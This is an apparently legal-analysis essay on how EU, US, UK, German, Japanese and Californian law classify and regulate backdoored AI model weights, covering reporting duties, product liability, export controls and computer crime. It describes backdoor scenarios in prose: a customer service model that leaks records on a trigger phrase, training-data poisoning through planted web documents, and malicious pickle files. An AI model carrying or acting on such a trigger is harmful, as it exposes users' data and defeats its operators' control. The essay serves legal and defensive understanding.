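One part of the Cyber Resilience Act already applies. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in their products, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms. The duty also covers products that were on the market before that date. A manufacturer sends each report to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform:

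- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month of the fuller notification if the problem is an incident

The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Like the CVE Program's definition, this isn't limited to code, so a backdoor in a product's model can qualify even if the weights are data.

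The manufacturer has to report a flaw only if someone is exploiting it. If researchers find a trigger but nobody has used it against customers, the 24-hour reporting deadline doesn't apply. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the final guidance, adds that if the flaw is in another company's component, attackers must have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The manufacturer must still deal with the flaw and tell whoever maintains the component, if anyone does.

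Backdoors make it hard to say when the reporting period starts. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) explains that a manufacturer becomes aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. A memory error often causes a crash that engineers can investigate, but a backdoored model gives an unexpected answer, as models without backdoors sometimes do. A company may therefore need weeks of testing to become reasonably certain of an attack.

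### Models, systems and defective products

The AI Act regulates models as a separate category rather than as code or data. It distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components, such as a user interface. The act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, apply whether the provider offers the model as a download or as an online service.

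Providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it for dangerous behavior, report serious incidents and protect it against attackers. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the model with 7 billion parameters in the earlier example took about 4.2 × 10²³ operations, less than a twentieth of that threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness, a news site, but providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

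The AI Act explicitly requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. This requirement is closer to the problem of behavioral backdoors than anything in the definition of computer code.

Coverage under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive does depend on whether something counts as software or information. The directive lets people claim compensation for injuries and some other damage from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. National laws based on it are due to cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Software counts as a product, even when people use it over the internet, and the preamble lists AI systems and firmware as examples. Information doesn't count, so a person who follows bad advice in an e-book can't use the directive to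 claim against the publisher.

Bare weights don't clearly match any of these examples. Under the AI Act's definitions, a model isn't an AI system until someone adds other components, and the directive doesn't define software. A publisher of weights could argue that the file is information, like an e-book. An injured person could answer that people read an e-book and decide what to do, whereas weights determine what a machine does without anyone reading them. The second argument seems better to me as policy, but no court has had to choose between them.

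### A weight file on a hub

Suppose a company uploads a language model to Hugging Face as safetensors files under the Apache 2.0 license. The download is free, and the company sells access to a hosted version. Its position under the Cyber Resilience Act depends on what the weights are, and also on the unsettled question of what a model's source code is:

| If the weights are | Likely result for the company |
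|---|---|
| data | The act doesn't cover the file. |
| software, and the weights are their own source code | The file is open-source software. The company has light duties or, if it uses the free download to make money from other services, full ones. |
| software, and the source code is the unpublished training data and code | The file isn't open-source software. The company probably has a manufacturer's full duties, although the download is free. |

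The last two rows differ because the act's definition of free and open-source software requires openly shared source code. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that "openly shared" means available to the public, and that a free license isn't enough if the source code is restricted. Free software without openly shared source code gets no special treatment. The act applies to products a company supplies as part of its business, even if users pay nothing for them.

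Treating weights as software can therefore place them under either the lightest or the heaviest regime for software. The AI Act avoids this difficulty by exempting openly licensed general-purpose models from some documentation duties if the provider publishes the weights and information about the architecture and use. The provider does not have to publish the training data. The same file could therefore qualify as open under one EU law but not the other.

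Some results under the Cyber Resilience Act are the same however weights are classified. The act doesn't cover a hobbyist who shares a model without any commercial purpose. Hosting files on an open repository doesn't by itself make a platform responsible for them as a distributor, so Hugging Face wouldn't have to vouch for each upload. The act would also do little about accounts like Mir2k, whose owners are unlikely to carry out a risk assessment or respond to a regulator.

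### A lock with a model inside

A manufacturer might build the same weights into a door lock that responds to spoken commands. If the model has a backdoor, anyone who knows the trigger phrase could open the lock.

The classification hardly matters here. The lock is a product with digital elements, and the manufacturer's duty to handle vulnerabilities covers the product and all its components. The manufacturer can't avoid this duty by arguing that the flaw is in data. Smart door locks are also classed as "important" products, which face stricter assessment before sale.

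The manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it chooses components. The act's preamble suggests four checks, but most of them suit ordinary software better than weights:

- The CE mark shows that a component's maker has declared that it complies, but a free model on a hub will rarely have one.
- A history of security updates shows that someone maintains the component, but publishers seldom issue security patches for weights.
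- Vulnerability databases list known flaws, but hardly any entries concern backdoors in weights.
- Additional security tests are possible, but they may miss the trigger.

Manufacturers must keep testing during the support period, which normally lasts at least five years. Orrick notes that they have to consider whether new threats require different tests, rather than just repeat the same ones. A lock maker that tested its model in 2026 might therefore have to test it again when a better backdoor scanner appears.

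Fine-tuning may create extra duties. Anyone who substantially modifies a product already on the market legally becomes its manufacturer, at least for the modified part, and CMS considers fine-tuning a strong indicator of such a modification. That seems too broad as a general rule. The legal test is whether a change alters the product's intended purpose or raises its security risk, and fine-tuning a lock's model to understand another accent might do neither. A lock maker that fine-tunes the model before the lock is first sold is already the manufacturer, so the rule adds no duties for it.

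Retraining the model to remove a known trigger would normally count as a security update, which isn't a substantial modification. But Addleshaw Goddard points out that a security update can count as a substantial modification if it introduces risks the original assessment didn't foresee. Because retraining can change unrelated behavior, the manufacturer would need to test the whole model again to rule out such risks.

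The AI Act sets a different threshold for fine-tuning. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the model with 7 billion parameters, that would be about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

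If a burglar uses the phrase and injures someone, the injured person can claim against the lock maker under the new liability directive, because the lock is a product whether its weights count as code or data. The burglar's part in the harm doesn't reduce the lock maker's liability. The classification could matter more for a claim against the publisher of the weights, but perhaps not much, because the directive also makes manufacturers of defective components liable. A component can be any intangible item, which seems broad enough to include data. Publishers of free and open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside a commercial activity.

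### The same model on a server

The lock maker could instead run the model on its own server and have the lock send recordings of spoken commands there. The Cyber Resilience Act would still cover the model as "remote data processing", because the maker is responsible for the software and the lock can't respond to spoken commands without it.

If the lock instead relies on another company's general-purpose model over the internet, the model isn't part of the product, because the act excludes cloud services that someone else designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The lock maker is still responsible for the lock and may have to report a severe incident if attackers open its customers' doors. For the lock maker, then, CMS is right that the choice between a commercial service and a downloaded model has little effect on the legal implications. But the company that runs the model doesn't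 become a manufacturer under the act just because a lock depends on the model.

The act normally doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a web browser. Addleshaw Goddard explains that it covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, not software they access remotely. Two companies could therefore run identical weights with the same backdoor, and only the one that sells them inside an app would have to report an attack within 24 hours. The difference depends on where the weights run, not on whether they are code or data.

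Other laws fill part of this gap. If the chatbot's provider also developed the model, it is still subject to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and to the new liability rules, which cover software on remote servers. Larger cloud companies also have security duties under the EU's NIS2 directive.

### Weights as technology in US export control

US export controls divide items into groups that include software and technology. Software means programs, which are sequences of instructions that a computer can execute. Technology is information, such as a blueprint or a manufacturing recipe, that people need to develop, produce or use something.

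In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put the weights of the most powerful closed models on its control list for the first time. It classed them as technology rather than software, under the number 4E091 (E stands for technology and D for software). The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, except those whose weights were already public. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the department said it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it.

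The choice of group could have mattered in practice. Under the general export rules, showing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, but handing over a compiled program doesn't. A laboratory with foreign researchers would therefore have reason to care whether its weights are treated as technology or as a compiled program, unless a rule exempts such transfers.

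This entry addresses the risk that foreign rivals will copy a model, whereas the 2023 guideline addresses the risk that a model will harm the computer that loads it. The first risk calls for keeping the weights secret and the second for handling them as an untrusted program, and the same weights can need both precautions.

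## Computer crime law and backdoored models

A court can convict someone who plants a backdoor in a model only if a criminal statute covers what they did, even if they clearly meant harm. Judges have less room to interpret terms broadly in criminal law than in product law. In Germany, for example, the constitution forbids them to extend an offence by analogy. If a statute punishes people who spread malicious programs, the defence can argue that a model's weights are a file of numbers, not a program.

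### Laws that cover data and laws that name only programs

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which is in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It prohibits knowingly transmitting a program or information and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorization. Weights are information whether or not they are also code, so a US prosecutor doesn't need to prove that they are code. Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is just as broad. It punishes people who supply an "article" for use in computer crime, and an article can be a program or data.

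Other laws are narrower. California bans "computer contaminants", which Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) defines as instructions designed to do things such as damage or transmit information without its owner's permission. Section 202c of Germany's criminal code refers to computer programs, both in the translation hosted by juris and in the German text in lexmea's *§ 202c StGB*. *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) sets minimum EU rules on computer crime. Its Article 7, *Tools used for committing offences*, also refers to programs, and Ireland kept that wording in Irish Statute Book's *Criminal Justice (Offences Relating to Information Systems) Act 2017* (2017). Japan punishes people who make or store records that give a computer unauthorized commands, an offence quoted in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022).

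| Offence | What the attacker sends or supplies | Does it cover bare weights? |
|---|---|---|
| US, damage to a computer | a "program, information, code, or command" | yes |
| UK, supplying articles | "any program or data held in electronic form" | yes |
| California, contaminants | a "set of computer instructions" | only if weights are instructions |
| Germany, section 202c | "computer programs", passwords or security codes | only if weights are a program |
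| EU, Article 7 | a "computer programme", an access code or similar data | only if weights are a program |
| Japan, unauthorized commands | records that give "unauthorized commands" | only if weights give commands |

The EU's definitions strengthen the defence's argument. The directive defines "computer data" to include programs, so programs are only one kind of data. It uses the broader term, "computer data", for the offence of interfering with a system, but refers only to programs in the offence covering tools. A separate EU tool offence for payment fraud does include "computer data", which suggests that lawmakers choose between the terms deliberately.

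A prosecutor could reply that weights are part of a program even if they aren't a program by themselves. California defines a program as instructions "and related data", which fits a model and the software that runs it. But the state's definition of a contaminant mentions only instructions. The prosecution would have an easier time against someone who had written the backdoor as source code and compiled it into weights with a tool like Tracr, because that person wrote a program.

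### A file that runs malware on loading

The wording of these laws matters little if the attack is a loader exploit. If a pickle file copies the user's saved passwords to a stranger's server when it is loaded, its operations are instructions under any of these laws, regardless of the weights stored with them.

Under the British act, an act is unauthorized unless someone responsible for the computer consents to it. The defence might say that the victim consented by opening the file on purpose, but agreeing to load a model doesn't include agreeing to hand over passwords. Ignoring TensorFlow's warning that models are programs may be careless, but it doesn't amount to consent either.

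Copying a password less obviously causes damage under the CFAA, which defines damage as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, because the password remains intact. A US prosecutor would therefore do better to charge the act's separate offence of accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. Germany's nearest equivalent, section 202a, applies only if the attacker circumvented some protection on the data, so how the victim stored the passwords could matter.

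Intent and causation are fairly easy to prove in this case. There is no legitimate reason for an image classifier to send passwords anywhere, and an investigator can point to the operation that does it. Although the victim started the program, the British statute treats causing an act to be done as doing it. The CFAA also covers attempts, so a prosecutor can bring charges before anyone loses data.

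### A free model with a hidden trigger

A behavioral backdoor is harder to prosecute. Suppose a publisher offers a free customer service model in safetensors format. A company downloads it and gives it access to customer records. Whenever a message contains a certain phrase, the model shows the records to the sender.

Uploading the file gives the publisher no access to the company's computers. The publisher gains access later, by typing the phrase into the company's public chatbot. Anyone may use the chatbot, so the publisher could claim to have had permission.

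The US Supreme Court addressed a related argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police sergeant didn't "exceed authorized access" under the CFAA when he used a valid login to look up a license plate for money. A person exceeds authorized access by entering files or databases that are off limits to them, not by misusing information they are allowed to see. The ruling probably wouldn't help the publisher, because other customers' records are off limits to someone using the chatbot, even though the company allows the model to read them.

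The CFAA's damage offence fits this backdoor poorly, because the company still has exactly the file it downloaded and a leak leaves the records unchanged. If the trigger phrase made an agent delete the records instead, the damage would be clear. A model that gives false answers in response to the phrase is an intermediate case. A prosecutor could argue that it impairs the integrity of the company's system, and the defence could answer that the system works exactly as it did when the company installed it.

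The defence would also stress that the company chose the model and connected it to the records. But the publisher relied on the company doing so, and the company agreed to a customer service model without knowing about the phrase. Most fraud victims likewise hand over their money willingly because someone has deceived them.

Britain's supply offence avoids much of this trouble. The publisher commits it by supplying the file intending it to be used for unauthorized access or to impair a computer. The prosecution doesn't have to show that anybody typed the phrase. The maximum sentence is two years. Britain also went further than the EU required. *Section 42*, an official note on a later amendment, explains that the offence already met Article 7 except for people who procure a tool to use themselves.

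A country that adopted only the directive's minimum rules could have a gap in its law on backdoored models. Its tool offence would require a program, and model weights might not count as one. Illegal access would require the attacker to infringe a security measure, and a publisher who only typed a sentence might not have done so. Interference with a system can consist of "inputting computer data", but the input must also seriously hinder or interrupt the system, and a chatbot that quietly leaks records keeps running.

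The prosecutor could charge the publisher over the trigger instead of the weights. Article 7 also covers passwords, access codes and "similar data" that give access to any part of a system, and it applies to people who produce or distribute them. In a door lock that uses a backdoored model, the secret phrase works as a password. This argument is speculative, but it does not depend on whether weights are code or data.

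In California, the classification could decide whether the publisher risks jail. A first offence of introducing a contaminant carries up to a year in county jail even if it causes no injury, which the statute defines as harm to data, programs or systems. If weights aren't instructions, a prosecutor could instead charge the publisher with providing a means of accessing a computer in violation of the statute. That offence doesn't mention instructions, and a backdoor is a means of access in the ordinary sense. But a first violation without injury is only an infraction, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000.

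### Japan's test of what users expect

Japan's offence concerns the difference between what a program does and what its users expect, which is close to what makes a backdoor objectionable. The leading case involved Coinhive, a service that let a website use its visitors' processors to earn cryptocurrency. In late 2017, the operator of a site about music made with voice synthesizers installed it without telling visitors. The operator was to receive 70% of the proceeds and Coinhive's makers the rest. The charge covered the period from October 30 to November 8.

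The trial court acquitted the operator, and the Tokyo High Court reversed this and imposed a fine of 100,000 yen. In January 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan restored the acquittal. It applied two tests:

- Do the program's actual functions differ from those that general users should recognize, given its name, the explanations that come with it and the ways people can use it?
- Is the program socially unacceptable, given among other things how much it affects the computer?

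Coinhive failed the first test because few people at the time knew that websites could earn money this way. It passed the second because the operator had limited how much of the processor it used, visitors wouldn't have noticed the slowdown, and the court thought it comparable to the advertising programs that people already accept.

The customer service model would fail both tests. Its name and documentation don't mention the phrase, and stealing customer records is not an accepted way to pay for free software. The word "commands" remains a difficulty, because the court wrote about programs throughout and the defence could argue that safetensors weights don't command anything. The offence also covers records in which unauthorized commands are "described", but that wording suits a poisoned chat template better, since its hidden instruction is readable text.

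### Proving who knew about the backdoor

Intent is probably the hardest thing to prove in any country. An investigator can read malware and see what it is for, but can't tell from a model's weights how a backdoor got there. The publisher may have planted it, or may have unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents. TrojAI's researchers also found triggers that nobody had planted. A signature can show who released the file, but not whether that person knew about the backdoor. A prosecutor would need other evidence, such as poisoned training examples on the publisher's computer or messages that mention the trigger phrase.

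An honest publisher faces little risk of liability under the CFAA. The damage offence requires intent, and the act separately bars civil suits over negligent design of hardware, software or firmware. If weights are data, that bar might not cover them. This would rarely matter, because the claimant would still have to prove a violation of the act, which requires more than negligence.

### Poisoned text on public websites

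An attacker who wants a backdoor in a company's model can write the 250 documents, put them on a website and wait for the company's crawler, the software that collects training text, to fetch them. The attacker never connects to the company's computers.

The CFAA's damage offence requires a transmission, not access, and ordinary prose counts as information that can be transmitted. A prosecutor could argue that someone who publishes text for a crawler to collect has caused the transmission. The defence would answer that the company running the crawler transmitted the text to itself.

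Under the British act, the attacker must do an unauthorized act "in relation to a computer". Writing on one's own website is authorized, so the prosecution would have to treat the effect on the company's training as the relevant act. If that argument succeeded, the remaining elements would be easier to prove than in the United States. Recklessness about impairing a program is enough, provided the attacker knew the act was unauthorized. The intent doesn't have to concern a particular computer or program, so the prosecution could succeed even though someone who leaves text on the web can't know which company will collect it.

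Some attackers would use comment forms on other people's sites in breach of the terms of service. The directive's preamble rules out criminal liability based only on such a breach. In *Van Buren*, the US Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers can make something off limits, or whether contracts and policies can too.

The harm depends on what the backdoor does. Souly and colleagues' models produced gibberish after the trigger, and a chatbot that responded this way to many customers might count as seriously hindered under EU rules. A chatbot whose backdoor leaks records might not, for the reason given earlier, although most victims would consider the leak worse.

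Causation would be the weakest part of the prosecution's case. The planted text has to get past the company's filters, and nearly all attempts to plant it through comment forms would probably fail. Even if the text reaches the training data, investigators must show that it produced the backdoor. The clearest test would be to retrain the model without the text, which costs too much for most criminal cases. Charging an attempt would avoid the need to prove causation, as long as there is good evidence of the attacker's intent.

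Broad wording also covers people whom few would call criminals. Some artists alter the pictures on their own sites with the intent of damaging image generators trained on them without permission. It seems wrong to punish these artists, but the word "information" does not distinguish them from attackers. A court would have to do so on the basis of authorization or intent.

### Stop signs, makeup and chatbots

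People can also fool a model without tampering with it. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) examines whether US law treats this as hacking. Boing Boing (2018) quotes two of the paper's examples: a company founder defaces a stop sign so that a driverless car misreads it, and a shoplifter wears makeup that defeats a grocery store's facial recognition. The paper considers the cases closely analogous under the CFAA, even though the shoplifter has every right to wear makeup and the founder has no right to deface the sign, because both people arguably "transmitted information purposely" to mislead a computer.

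Neither of them accessed a computer in the everyday sense. The damage offence doesn't require access, and California defines the term so broadly that the founder might have accessed one under its law. The definition includes causing input to a computer system, and the statute explicitly covers systems in motor vehicles. Stickers on a stop sign cause input to the car's computer, but so does anyone who crosses the road in front of the car, also without the owner's permission.

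It is harder to decide whether fooling a model counts as damaging it, because the car's software is the same before and after it passes the sign. The British act helps the prosecution because it covers temporary impairment of a computer's operation. The CFAA covers "any impairment" to a system's integrity, and a detector that misses a stop sign is arguably impaired while it does so. But every classifier makes mistakes, and people don't usually consider a system broken because it has made one.

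Intent and causation are simpler to prove than for poisoned text, since the founder chose the place and the crash follows within seconds. The CFAA's damage offence carries up to 20 years in prison if it causes serious injury, and up to life if it causes death. A prosecutor could also bring charges outside computer crime law, because theft and endangering drivers are crimes whatever the sensor was.

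An attack encoded in a strand of DNA shows where the line between hacking and deception might go. Kohno, one of Calo's co-authors, had helped create the attack, which took over the computer that processed the DNA's sequence. According to Quartz's *A legal question for the AI age*, Calo thinks this could count as hacking under the CFAA. The DNA exploited a flaw in the software that read it and made the computer run the attacker's instructions, much as a malicious model file does to a loader. The stop sign only made the car's own model give a wrong answer. Calling the DNA attack hacking and the stop sign deception would fit ordinary usage better than the CFAA's text, which doesn't distinguish them.

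A backdoor's trigger is also just an input, but it is closer to the DNA example. Typing it is more like using a copied key than wearing makeup, because the person who types it relies on a change that somebody secretly made to the model.

Attacks on chatbots and online classifiers raise the question of authorization more directly, because the attacker has an account. Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) warned in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* that US courts disagreed about the CFAA's access rules, so copying a model through repeated queries could be a crime in some parts of the country and legal in others. They expected the Supreme Court to choose a narrow reading in *Van Buren*, and thought this would improve security because researchers could test systems with less fear.

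The court's ruling gives a person who asks a chatbot questions that its terms forbid a better defence against a charge of exceeding authorized access. It doesn't affect the damage offence, which doesn't contain that phrase, so it wouldn't clearly protect someone whose inputs make a system fail. Calo and Kohno discussed the subject again in May 2024, on a panel described in UW Tech Policy Lab's *Is tricking a robot hacking?* (2024).

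### Protection for good-faith research

An engineer who downloads a model and looks for triggers on their own computer needs no legal protection, because the access offences don't apply when the computer's owner consents. This is true whether the weights are code or data. Legal risk begins when the model runs on someone else's server or when the engineer publishes a backdoored example.

The CFAA exempts police and intelligence agencies but not researchers. In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research, meaning tests that aim to find or fix a security flaw and that avoid harm. This policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. It also covers only security flaws, so testing a chatbot for a planted trigger easily qualifies, but testing it for bad medical advice may not. Calo and colleagues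 had called for an exemption in the law itself for research aimed at improvement and accountability.

The British act has no defence for good-faith research either, though Britain's security minister said in December 2025 that the government was considering one. The EU's directive helps somewhat more. Its preamble says that people a company assigns to test its security shouldn't be liable, and it asks member states to make it possible to detect and report security gaps legally. An uninvited researcher can rely only on the second statement, which is much weaker.

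Companies can fill part of the gap by giving permission in advance, as many do in their vulnerability disclosure policies. Because the British offences depend on consent, this permission can make a test lawful, not just make a complaint unlikely. Digregorio and colleagues, for example, got Hugging Face's permission before uploading their malicious test files. But a company can consent only for computers it is responsible for, not for those of other businesses that run the same model.

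Publishing a backdoored model so that others can test their scanners is riskier, and British and EU law treat it differently. In Britain, it is an offence to supply an article believing that it is likely to be used in a computer crime, even if the supplier doesn't want it to be. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, reports that this rule led to the removal of at least one website listing tools for security teams. The EU's test depends on what a tool was mainly designed for and what the person charged intended, so supplying a model built for research would not be an offence under it. Jisc objects that this test focuses on the wrong person, because an attacker could misuse a tool created for an innocent purpose. Someone who passed such a research model off as an ordinary one might then escape the tool offence, even if weights counted as a program.

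German lawyers have argued over the same point. *Kritische Würdigung des „Hackerparagrafen" 202c Abs. 1 Nr. 2 Strafgesetzbuch* (Schuster, 2008) sets out two readings of a program's "purpose" in section 202c. Under the broad reading, the offence could cover any tool that people can use for crime, including those that companies use to test their own networks, while the narrow reading covers only tools made primarily for crime. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court declined to take up complaints about the law (*2 BvR 2233/07*, reported by HRR-Strafrecht) and favored the narrow reading, under which a scanner's test model would be legal.
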